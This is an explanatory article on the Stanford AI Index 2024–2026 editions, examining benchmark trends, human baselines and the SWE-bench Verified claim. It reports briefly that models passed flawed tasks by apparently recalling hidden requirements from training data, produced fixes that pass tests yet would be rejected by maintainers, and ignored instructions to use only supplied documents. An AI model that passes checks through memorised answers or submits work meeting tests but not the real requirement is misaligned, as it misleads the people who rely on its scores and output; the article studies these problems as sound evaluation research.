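Stanford HAI also strengthened its conclusion about human performance, writing that people were still ahead in very few categories of task and that AI had passed the human baseline on MATH by 7.9 percentage points. But this conclusion depends on which categories one counts. The same chapter reports that AI systems solved 35.5% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming test with a human standard of 97%, and 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

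#### More computation for each answer

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem in many small steps and checks its work along the way before answering, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer almost at once. Researchers call this extra computation *test-time compute* because it happens when someone uses the model rather than during training.

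The edition compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, using scores that OpenAI published. Each model had one attempt per question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 |
| MMLU, questions from 57 subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

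AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is part of the selection process for the US International Mathematical Olympiad team. Its problems usually take many steps, and an early mistake makes the final answer wrong, so extra time to work and check should help. Long reasoning helps less with questions about historical facts, because it can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. That may be one reason for the small gain on MMLU, although GPT-4o's score also left room for a gain of only 12 points.

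The improvement came with a higher price. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $15 and $60. This is six times as much, which the edition's summary gives as "nearly six times".

The difference in cost per answer can be much larger, because the user also pays for o1's reasoning tokens. If GPT-4o answered a question in 500 tokens and o1 needed 5,000, GPT-4o's output would cost half a cent and o1's would cost 30 cents, or 60 times as much.

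Users also had to wait longer for o1 than for GPT-4o. O1 is 30 times slower according to the summary, but about 41 times slower according to the detailed figures, in which the first token appears after 29.7 seconds with o1 and 0.72 seconds with GPT-4o.

Test-time compute makes yearly records harder to compare. If one year's best score comes from a model that answers immediately and the next year's from a model that reasons for half a minute, part of the gain comes from using more compute on each question. The gain is still real, since earlier models could not use the extra time as well, but a user who needs thousands of cheap, fast answers will not get all of it.

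#### Smaller models

The edition also reported on efficiency that small models had become much better. In 2022, according to Stanford HAI, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction in two years.

The starting point exaggerates the fall, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had presented the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla in March 2022, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold. That is still a large improvement, and it matters because smaller models usually run faster and cost less, and some can run on a phone or laptop.

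A score of 60% was no longer impressive by 2024, however, when the best model reached 92.3%. A fixed level of ability had become much cheaper to reach, as with the training costs in earlier editions, but the best available answers were becoming more expensive, as the prices of o1 show.

#### Agents against the clock

The 2025 edition concluded cautiously that AI agents showed "early promise". Its main evidence was RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks released in 2024 and used to compare AI agents with human experts under different time limits.

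The best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours for the work, but only half as high when given 32 hours. Testing at only one of these time limits would therefore give a misleading picture of how agents compare with people.

A likely explanation is that an agent can write and test code within minutes, while a person needs time to understand the problem. Given more hours, people seem better than agents at learning from failed attempts and changing their approach. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this, but they show that a comparison of agents with human experts means little without a time limit.

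Agents had already matched the experts on some tasks, such as writing Triton kernels, which are small programs that make calculations run efficiently on graphics chips. The agents wrote them faster and at lower cost.

The main technical concern in the 2025 edition was reasoning. Even models like o1 could not reliably solve arithmetic and planning problems that have provably correct solutions, especially problems larger than those in their training. Stanford HAI warned that this made the models less suitable for high-risk uses.

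### The 2026 edition

The performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's technical progress as "a story of wonder and speed". Its claim of acceleration is most specific for software engineering and computer use, where it describes the pace of improvement as "rapidly accelerating" but still places AI below the human baseline.

#### Agents that finish the job

Most of the large gains in the edition belong to agents:

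| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Earlier score | Latest score in the edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out technical jobs by typing commands | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) |
| GAIA | Answer questions by browsing the web and reading files | About 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | About 17% (2024) | 64.4% (early 2026) |
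| WebArena | Find information and change settings on websites | About 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) |
| Cybench | Break into practice systems | 15% (2024) | 93% (early 2026) |

Terminal-Bench covers work that a software developer might do in a day, such as compiling a program, training a model or setting up a server. The agent has to plan the steps and carry them out without help. In HAI's article on the edition, Lynch describes the rise to 77.3% as progress on "real-world tasks". The tasks are realistic, but they come from one kind of work, so the result does not measure how well an agent would organise a conference or handle an insurance claim.

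Cybench consists of 40 exercises from security competitions. Each requires finding a weakness in a computer system and using it to recover a hidden piece of text. A score of 15% means 6 solved exercises, and 93% means 37. The creators estimated each exercise's difficulty from how long the first human competitors to solve it took, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Stanford HAI describes the benchmark's difficulty ceiling as very high, but agents had solved all but three exercises.

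According to the chapter, Cybench had the steepest rate of improvement of any benchmark in its section on agents, but GAIA probably improved faster. GAIA gained about 54 percentage points in eight months. Cybench's gain of 78 points was the largest, but it took more than a year.

Even so, agents were not dependable. Stanford HAI estimates that they failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. That may be too often for unsupervised work, even though the scores show impressive progress.

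#### Was progress accelerating?

Showing that progress accelerated requires comparing one year's gain with the previous year's. Terminal-Bench scores rose from 20% to 77.3%, about 57 percentage points in a year, but this gain alone does not show whether progress sped up. The chapter describes the gains on WebArena as steady, which suggests a constant rate of progress there.

Models improved much less on some professional tests. The 2026 edition added several of these, covering tax, mortgage documents, corporate finance and law, and the leading models mostly scored between 60% and 90%. On TaxEval, which has more than 1,500 questions checked by experts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was first with 77.1%. All 15 models in the chart were within about three points of it, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Scores on tax questions had therefore risen by at most about three points in more than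 a year, while agents improved by 50 points or more on some other tests.

CaseLaw, a test of legal research, shows a similar pattern. GPT-4.1, by then an older model, came second with 69.9% and beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Stanford HAI reports that models often relied on their general knowledge in this test, even when told to use only the documents provided.

One possible explanation is that developers can train agents effectively on tasks with a clear result. A computer can check whether a program runs or whether an agent has found the hidden text, so the agent can practise thousands of times. It is harder to check automatically whether a legal argument properly uses a court decision. Whatever the cause, the evidence for very fast progress in computing tasks is stronger than the evidence for a general acceleration.

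#### The olympiad medal

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of the 42 points. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver.

The score rose by the equivalent of one problem, but most of the progress was in how the systems worked, which a chart of medal scores would not show. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems then needed days of computation. Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the 4.5 hours that human contestants have.

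Stanford HAI reported the medal alongside the finding that the best models could not reliably read a clock. Researchers call this mix of great strengths and surprising weaknesses "jagged intelligence".

#### No single direction

In the introduction to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, the co-chairs, Gil and Perrault, wrote that the data "does not point in a single direction" and described a field growing faster than the systems around it could adapt. Their statement covers the whole report, including business and society. Generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of organisations were using AI. The average score on an index of how openly companies describe their models had fallen from 58 to 40.

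This is consistent with the claim that AI capability was accelerating, because a technology can improve quickly while rules, schools and methods of measurement lag behind. But it makes the edition hard to summarise with one number or slogan, since the cybersecurity scores and the tax scores give very different impressions, even when both are quoted accurately.

### Six editions compared

| Edition | Main message | Typical tests | Comparison with people | Stated worry |
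|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Image recognition is becoming an industry, and language systems are outrunning their tests | ImageNet, SuperGLUE, SQuAD | Baselines for individual tests | A shortage of good tests |
| 2022 | Training is cheaper, and extra data helps to set records | ImageNet, SuperGLUE, Procgen | AI slightly ahead on some language tests | Bias and toxic language |
| 2023 | Gains on established tests are marginal, while generative AI reaches the public | ImageNet, VQA, MMLU | AI ahead on VQA but behind on VCR | False statements made with confidence |
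| 2024 | AI beats people on some tasks but not on all | MMMU, GPQA, SWE-bench, Arena | AI behind in mathematics, visual common sense and planning | Deepfakes, elections and invented facts |
| 2025 | AI masters new tests faster than ever | MMMU, GPQA, SWE-bench, RE-Bench | People ahead in very few categories | Unreliable reasoning in high-risk uses |
| 2026 | Capability is accelerating and outpacing its tests | Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, Cybench | People still ahead in software engineering and computer use | Unreliable tests, and institutions that adapt too slowly |

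Between 2021 and 2025, the typical test changed from a narrow task to a difficult exam. In 2021 specialised programs held the records, and the human baseline on ImageNet was only one student's score. By 2025 a single general model could compete with scientists on questions from their own fields. The claim that AI had passed a human baseline therefore meant much more in 2025 than in 2021, even though the wording was similar.

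In 2026 the emphasis moved from answering exam questions to completing work. An agent succeeds on a WebArena task, for example, only if the website ends up in the right state, however good the agent's explanation sounds. The chapter's main conclusions now also covered the reliability of the tests. In earlier editions the main criticism of tests had been that they were too easy, and the 2025 edition had discussed errors and leaked questions in the body of the chapter but not in its list of conclusions. The 2026 edition also reversed a finding from the year before, reporting that the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models had begun to widen again.

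## How does the report compare AI with human performance on one chart?

Since its 2024 edition, the AI Index has compared AI's progress with human performance in a chart called "Select AI Index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance". Each benchmark has its own line, and a horizontal line at 100% marks human performance. The chart runs from 2012 to the last full year before publication. In the 2026 version, at least seven of the eleven benchmark lines end above 100%.

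The height of a line depends on the best AI score and the score of the people it is compared with. The human score is often less certain. For one benchmark it comes from a single person who tried 20 problems, and for another nobody took the test.

### The benchmarks and their crossing years

Stanford HAI introduced the chart in the 2024 edition with nine benchmarks, one for each kind of task. The 2025 edition dropped three of them and added two harder ones, GPQA Diamond and MMMU. The 2026 edition kept those eight and added OSWorld, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

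| Benchmark | Editions that plot it | AI first above 100% |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 2015 |
| SQuAD 1.1, basic reading | 2024 | 2017 or 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0, harder reading | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 2019 |
| VQA, questions about pictures | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Between 2020 and 2022 |
| SuperGLUE, English understanding | 2024, 2025, 2026 | January 2021 |
| aNLI, plausible inference | 2024 | 2021 or 2022 |
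| VCR, questions about film scenes | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| MMLU, questions from 57 subjects | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 2023 |
| MATH, competition problems | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 2025, 2026 | 2024 |
| MMMU, college questions with images | 2025, 2026 | Depends on the baseline |
| OSWorld, computer tasks | 2026 | Not by 2025 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 2026 | Unclear, no baseline printed |
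| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 2026 | Not by 2025 |

Three of the dates are uncertain because the editions disagree. According to the 2024 edition, AI passed people in basic reading in 2017, visual reasoning in 2020 and inference in 2021. But in the 2021 and 2022 editions, the best scores on VQA, the visual reasoning test, were still below the human baseline. In the 2022 edition, AI was also slightly behind people on aNLI, the inference test. The reading test, SQuAD 1.1, was released in June 2016, and according to the 2021 edition, systems took 25 months to reach the human baseline, so they reached it in mid-2018 at the earliest.

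The chart may have caused the confusion. It joins yearly points with lines, so if AI is below the human baseline one year and above it the next, the line crosses 100% between the two, and a reader can easily pick the earlier year. A one-year error hardly changes the overall picture, but it matters more when measuring how long a benchmark lasted. SQuAD 1.1 lasted either one year or two, depending on which year is used.

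### The formula

For each year, HAI divides the best AI score by the human baseline:

human-relative score = (best AI score of the year ÷ human baseline) × 100%

Three benchmarks in the 2026 edition show how this works, using the scores and baselines that Stanford HAI prints later in the chapter:

- GPQA Diamond: 93 ÷ 81.2 = 114.5%
- MMMU: 88.2 ÷ 88.6 = 99.5%
- OSWorld: 66.3 ÷ 72.35 = 91.6%

The result is a ratio, not a difference in percentage points. For example, AI's 14.5% lead on GPQA Diamond is a gap of 11.8 percentage points in raw scores.

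The MMMU figure also has a small problem with dates. The human-performance chart stops at 2025, but the score of 88.2% belongs to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which other charts in the chapter date to February 2026. The best model from 2025 was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 87.6%, or 98.9% of the human baseline.

#### Each line has a ceiling

No system can get more than 100% of the questions right, so no line can rise above 100 divided by the human baseline. The baseline for GPQA Diamond is 81.2%, so its line can reach at most 100 ÷ 81.2, or about 123%. The limit for ImageNet, which has a baseline of 94.9%, is about 105%.

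A line on the chart may flatten because scores are close to the maximum. The best ImageNet score in the 2022 edition, 99.02%, is 104.3% of the human baseline. A perfect score would have raised the line by only about one more point, so its flatness since then is not evidence that image recognition has stopped improving.

The ceilings also make it misleading to compare the heights of two lines. Measured by errors, AI's lead over people is larger in image recognition than in science, even though the line for ImageNet (104.3%) is lower than the line for GPQA Diamond (114.5%). The person who set the ImageNet baseline was wrong on 5.1% of the pictures and the best system on about 1%, so the person made about five times as many errors. On GPQA Diamond, the experts were wrong on 18.8% of the questions and AI on 7%, so the experts made less than three times as many errors.

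#### Some lines start above zero

Guessing causes a similar distortion at the bottom of the chart. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a system that guesses at random gets about 25% right. Dividing that by the human baseline of 89.8% puts random guessing at about 28% of human performance.

According to DailyAI, the average model scored just over 30% on MMLU in the benchmark's early days. The chart shows that as about a third of human performance, although those models were barely better than chance. Guessing doesn't raise scores this way on OSWorld, where an agent that clicks at random will complete almost none of the tasks.

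### Who the humans were

The appendix to the 2026 edition has no list of human baselines. In the chapter, HAI gives baselines for GPQA Diamond, MMMU and OSWorld but not for AIME or SWE-bench Verified. Readers have to go to the papers that introduced the benchmarks to find out who was tested to set the baselines.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | Who set it | Ceiling of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 94.9% | One trained annotator | 105% |
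| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.5 | Paid online workers | 112% |
| VQA | 80.8% | Paid online workers | 124% |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Mostly paid online workers | 111% |
| MMLU | 89.8% | Nobody (an estimate) | 111% |
| MATH | 90% | One olympiad gold medallist | 111% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | Specialists in each science | 123% |
| MMMU | 88.6% | Final-year university students, best result | 113% |
| OSWorld | 72.35% | Computer science students | 138% |

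The usual human baseline for ImageNet is the score of one annotator, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more, choosing from 1,000 categories that include many breeds of dog. It therefore represents a careful, trained person rather than a typical one. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12% of them wrong.

The paper that introduced the MATH benchmark reports a test in which several university students each had an hour to solve 20 problems, calculating by hand. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics solved 8, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, or 90%, and missed the other two because of arithmetic mistakes.

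Twenty problems are too few for a precise baseline. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval). AI's lead of 7.9 percentage points in the 2025 edition is well within that uncertainty.

The expert score for **MMLU**, 89.8%, is an estimate averaged over all subjects. Where the benchmark's creators had results from the real exams that supplied the questions, they used the 95th-percentile score. Otherwise, they made an educated guess. No single person could be expected to reach 89.8%, because the average assumes a different strong candidate in each subject, such as medicine, law or physics. Online workers who took the test scored 34.5%.

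**GPQA Diamond.** The experts had a PhD in the relevant field or were working towards one. Their score of 81.2% probably overestimates how well such experts would normally do, because the creators selected the Diamond questions largely from those that experts had answered correctly. OpenAI later recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and they scored 69.7%. Against that baseline, AI's 93% would be 133% of human performance instead of 114.5%.

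For MMMU, the "human experts" were final-year university students, three for each of 30 subjects. They could consult textbooks but not the internet.

The students who attempted the OSWorld tasks knew how to use a computer but had not seen them before. They took a median of about two minutes per task, according to Stanford HAI. People who use the same programs every day at work would probably do better.

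The human baseline for VQA partly measures how often people agree. An answer earns full marks if at least three of ten people gave it, so a sensible answer in unusual words can lose marks. The human score of 80.8% therefore does not mean that people misunderstood one picture in five.

The missing AIME baseline must be above about 80%, or 12 or 13 of the 15 problems, for the leading models' line to fit on the 2026 chart. The chart's scale goes up to 120%, and those models were close to full marks on AIME by the end of 2025. The median contestant usually solves about five problems, so HAI was probably comparing AI with very strong contestants, but the edition does not identify them.

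### How the baseline changes the crossing year

The human score on a chart depends on which people are chosen, as MMMU shows. The benchmark has three published human results: 76.2% for the lowest-scoring students, 82.6% for the middle group and 88.6% for the best. Stanford HAI used the middle result in the 2025 edition and the best one in the 2026 edition's MMMU chart.

| Human reference | Best AI score of 2024 (78.2%) | Best AI score in early 2026 (88.2%) | AI first above 100% |
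|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 76.2% | 102.6% | 115.7% | 2024 |
| Middle, 82.6% | 94.7% | 106.8% | 2025 |
| Best, 88.6% | 88.3% | 99.5% | Not by early 2026 |

The same AI scores can thus support three different conclusions. The change can also affect comparisons between the two editions. HAI does not state which baseline the human-performance chart uses, but if it redrew the line with the higher one, the point for 2024 fell from 94.7% to 88.3% although no model had become worse. In the main findings of the 2026 edition, HAI writes that some models "meet or exceed human baselines" in multimodal reasoning, among other areas. That is clearly true when AI is compared with the middle group, but it was still 0.4 percentage points below the best group.

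Other lines on the chart would also move with a different baseline. If the baseline for MATH were the doctoral student's 40%, AI would have passed it in 2022 instead of 2024, because Google's Minerva model solved about half of the problems that year. If the baseline for ImageNet were the second annotator's score, AI would have caught up in 2013 instead of 2015. HAI used the stronger person both times, which made it harder to show that AI had overtaken people.

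The year AI passed the human baseline on MMLU depends on how the developer tested the model. Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass it, scoring 90.04% in December 2023, 0.24 percentage points above the baseline. Stanford HAI pointed out in the 2025 edition that Google had used a prompting method that other developers did not, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. With the more common method, which shows the model five example questions, Google reported 83.7%, or 93% of the baseline. AI's lead became clearer in 2024, when the best score reached 92.3%.

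### The case for the chart

Raw scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison. The best model in the 2026 edition scored 57.7% on LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long documents. Human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%, so the questions were evidently very hard, at least at that speed, and 57.7% is a better result than it would be in most exams.

A human baseline also partly corrects for bad questions. If a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, people are likely to lose marks on it too, which lowers the baseline. The correction is rough because people and models do not always lose marks on the same questions.

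Using one scale for different tests also lets readers compare their histories. When MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, or 49% of the human baseline. When GPQA came out in 2023, the best AI score on the Diamond questions was 38.8%, or 48% of its baseline. Both tests have four possible answers per question, and AI started about halfway to the baseline on both. AI then took more than three years to pass the human baseline on MMLU and about 13 months on GPQA Diamond. This is only one pair of tests, but comparing them is fairer than comparing tests on which AI started at very different levels.

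The chart is also easy to understand, which is important in a report for policymakers and journalists. In their message to readers of the 2024 edition, the Index's co-directors wrote that the best AI systems of a decade earlier could not classify objects in images as well as people could. The chart shows at a glance that this has changed, and no reasonable choice of human baseline would reverse that result. AI passed even the strictest human reference score for ImageNet more than ten years ago.

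### The case against it

#### Weak baselines

The problems with human baselines extend well beyond this chart. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims that AI is better than people. Their recommendations include describing who took part and testing people and models under comparable conditions.

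Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at SuperGLUE and SQuAD in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* They found that people had often answered a small sample of the questions, while the AI systems answered all of them. They also found errors in the official answers and little information about the workers' pay or motivation. AI's first lead over people on SuperGLUE was only half a point, and such problems could easily account for it.

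These criticisms matter most when a line is close to 100%, so they cast doubt on the exact year AI passed people on SuperGLUE or MMLU. They matter much less for GPQA Diamond, where AI leads both groups of experts by more than ten percentage points.

#### Unequal conditions

The people and the AI systems often worked under different rules. For example, the people who tried MATH and LongBench v2 had strict time limits. A LongBench document can be as long as a book, so the experts would presumably have done better with a whole day. A time limit is reasonable if the aim is to compare speed, but the chart's title refers only to performance.

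The chart also favours AI by using only the best AI score for each year. The human score is usually a single measurement, and for several benchmarks it is an average over ordinary participants. The chart therefore mixes comparisons of the best AI with the average person and with the best person, which measure different things.

#### Benchmarks missing from the chart

The 2026 chapter also gives human baselines for several benchmarks that HAI left off the chart. The same formula works for them:

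| Benchmark | Best AI score in the edition | Human baseline | Human-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, tasks on websites | 74.3% | 78.24% | 95.0% |
| Video-MMMU, learning from videos | 66.0% | 74.44% | 88.7% |
| GAIA, questions for a general assistant | 74.5% | 92% | 81.0% |
| ClockBench, reading clocks | 50.6% | 90.7% | 55.8% |

All four would end below 100%, and ClockBench far below. The chart therefore makes AI look better than the chapter as a whole does. There may be innocent reasons for leaving them out. HAI wants one benchmark per kind of task, and WebArena and GAIA overlap with OSWorld. LongBench v2 is also missing, though it would be at 107%.

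The Video-MMMU score was out of date as well. Stanford HAI took it from a leaderboard whose best entry was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and wrote that no model had reached the human baseline as of 2025. But Google had reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which is 118% of the baseline.

#### People and AI as rivals

A more basic objection is that the chart compares people and AI working separately on the same tests. In practice, a person often chooses the task, then checks and corrects the AI's answer. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson, who is on the Index's steering committee, have argued for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve problems together. HAI discusses the proposal in the 2026 edition but includes no such test on the chart.

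Testing experts and AI together would help employers decide how to use them. An employer who learns from the chart that AI scores 114.5% of the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond still does not know whether an expert working with AI would do better than AI alone. The expert might correct some of the 7% of answers that the AI gets wrong, or might overrule it when it is right.

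## Did coding performance rise from 60% to nearly 100% in one year?

Raw scores did not rise that far. This is the 2026 edition's best-known claim, and it is about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix bugs in real software. The highest score in the edition's own chart is 76.8%. "Nearly 100%" seems to be a score relative to human performance, but Stanford HAI does not give the human baseline. The starting figure of 60% also conflicts with the 71.7% that the 2025 edition gave for 2024.

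### How the benchmark works

The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a bug that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a developer later fixed. The AI model receives the report and the whole project as it was before the fix.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login code searched the database even when there was no username. The developers fixed this with a check that skips the search if the username or password is missing.

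Two groups of automated tests check the model's fix. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second group already passes and should still pass after the fix, which shows that the model has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it solves the task only if every test passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

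Some of the original tasks were unfair because the report was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. It released them with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). A score of 76.8% therefore means 384 solved tasks.

The score also depends on the agent program, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its agent program, test environments and usage limits.

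### Different versions of the claim

Stanford HAI made the claim in the performance chapter and, in different words, in the takeaways at the front of the full report. Several outside accounts then repeated it. Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out* (2026) appeared on launch day, and Stark Insider's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index* (2026) is dated 14 April. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* reprints part of the takeaways. In June, Vaughan's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (2026) rounded the figure up in its headline.

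| Source | Score after the rise | Mentions the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, performance chapter | "close to 100%" | Not in that sentence |
| Stanford HAI, takeaways | "near 100% of meeting the human baseline" | Yes |
| Analytics Drift | "near 100% of the human baseline" | Yes |
| Stark Insider | "nearly 100 percent" | No |
| OODA Loop | "near 100%" | No |
| Vaughan | "SWE-bench at 100%" | No |

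Without the human baseline, the claim seems to mean that AI could solve almost every task. The chapter's wording can lead readers to this mistake, although the context helps, because the sentence is in a paragraph about the human-performance chart and comes just after a statement that models were still below the baseline on this benchmark.

The launch-day article already mentions the human baseline. This makes it less likely that HAI added the baseline to the takeaways after publication, although the clumsy phrase there looks like a late addition. OODA Loop's text matches the takeaway except for the missing words, and it opens with HAI's description of itself, so HAI's website probably carried a shorter version. There is no evidence that HAI issued a correction.

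### The missing human baseline

Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI charts the ten best raw scores as of February 2026. They range from 70.8% to 76.8%, with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place. The SWE-bench team ran every model in the same agent program, mini-SWE-agent, so the differences come from the models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they were not reported by the models' own developers.

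Developers can get higher scores with their own agent programs. According to OpenAI, the record was 80.9% in February 2026, so no raw score from 2025 was close to 100%.

The missing human baseline should be between 76.8% and about 85%. It would be 76.8% if HAI converted a score of 76.8% to exactly 100%, and about 85% if HAI used a score of 80.9% and counted 95% as "close to 100%".

No one seems to have published a test of people on the 500 tasks that could have supplied the human baseline. The obvious baseline would be 100%, since developers fixed every fault and their fixes pass the tests. As a share of that baseline, the best AI score is still 76.8%.

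*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a lower human figure. METR asked the people who maintain three of the projects to review 47 of the original human fixes, and they would have accepted only 68%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the AI score of 76.8%, which a computer marked. Dividing 76.8% by 68% would give 113%, which would put AI above people and contradict the chapter.

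### Where the 60% came from

The 2025 AI Index gives a best score of 71.7% for 2024, from OpenAI's o3 model. If that score were 60% of a human baseline, the baseline would be 119.5%, which is impossible. The two editions must have used different data for 2024.

The two years' scores can be compared without knowing the baseline, because dividing both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. If the 2025 score is at 100% on the chart, the 2024 score should be 60% of the 2025 score. The table includes several possible starting scores, including the 40% to 52% that METR gives for leading models in early 2025.

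| Possible score for 2024 | Share of 76.8% | Share of 80.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 71.7%, o3 | 93% | 89% |
| 64.6%, next best in the 2025 edition | 84% | 80% |
| 52%, top of METR's range | 68% | 64% |
| 40%, bottom of METR's range | 52% | 49% |

A starting score between 46% and 49% would give the 60% in the claim, so HAI probably left out the more elaborate agent systems near the top of the 2025 edition's chart, as well as o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but released only to safety testers. Leaving them out would be defensible, but it would make the rise look much larger. With o3 included, AI would have gone from about 90% of the final score to 100%.

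HAI may instead have mixed two scales. Several systems in the 2025 edition had raw scores between 60% and 65%, so "60%" could be a raw score and "close to 100%" a score relative to human performance. In that case, the difference between them would not measure a rise in performance.

### Was coding progress accelerating?

In the takeaways, Stanford HAI uses the claim as evidence that AI capability "is not plateauing". The raw scores support this. HAI also writes that progress is accelerating, but on this benchmark it seems to have slowed. The best score for 2023 was 4.4%. If the score for 2024 was about 48%, AI gained roughly 44 percentage points in 2024 and at most 33 in 2025. If o3 counts toward 2024, the gains were 67 points in 2024 and at most 9 in 2025.

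A comparison over a shorter period keeps the agent program nearly constant. The SWE-bench team reported 65% with mini-SWE-agent in July 2025 and a best result of 76.8% in February 2026, a gain of about 12 points in seven months, although the team revised the program in between.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI capability, because the benchmark was running out of tasks that a model could fairly be expected to solve. When the record rose only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

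### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task description never mentioned. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks code for mistakes, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixes the fault correctly but chooses another name fails. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single fault, but its tests check the fixes for three.

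The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that were hard for its model. Even so, the 82 bad tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. This is within the range where HAI's missing baseline would have to fall, so a baseline below 100% is not absurd. But nobody measured that baseline by testing people. HAI also does not mention the audit in its section on SWE-bench, although OpenAI had published it seven weeks before the edition came out.

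The audit also found contamination, meaning that some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting in training, from a later version of Django.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification code. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen part of the benchmark, but it does not measure how many points they gained from that.

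OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work, so it stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a commercial reason to dismiss the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had held the record for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI's evidence shows that its own model was contaminated too, and it published examples that others can check.

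Scores kept rising after the audit. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, or 443 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the flawed group, so the model must have passed at least 25 that OpenAI considered flawed. It may have guessed or remembered their hidden requirements, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

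Passing the tests is also a lower standard than developers apply to each other's work. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them whether a person or an AI wrote each one. About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to add to the project, even after METR adjusted for how strictly the maintainers judged human work.

Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not properly solve the reported problem. METR expressed the models' scores as a percentage of the score for human fixes. On that scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automatic tests did.

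The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt each, while a human developer can usually respond to comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better.

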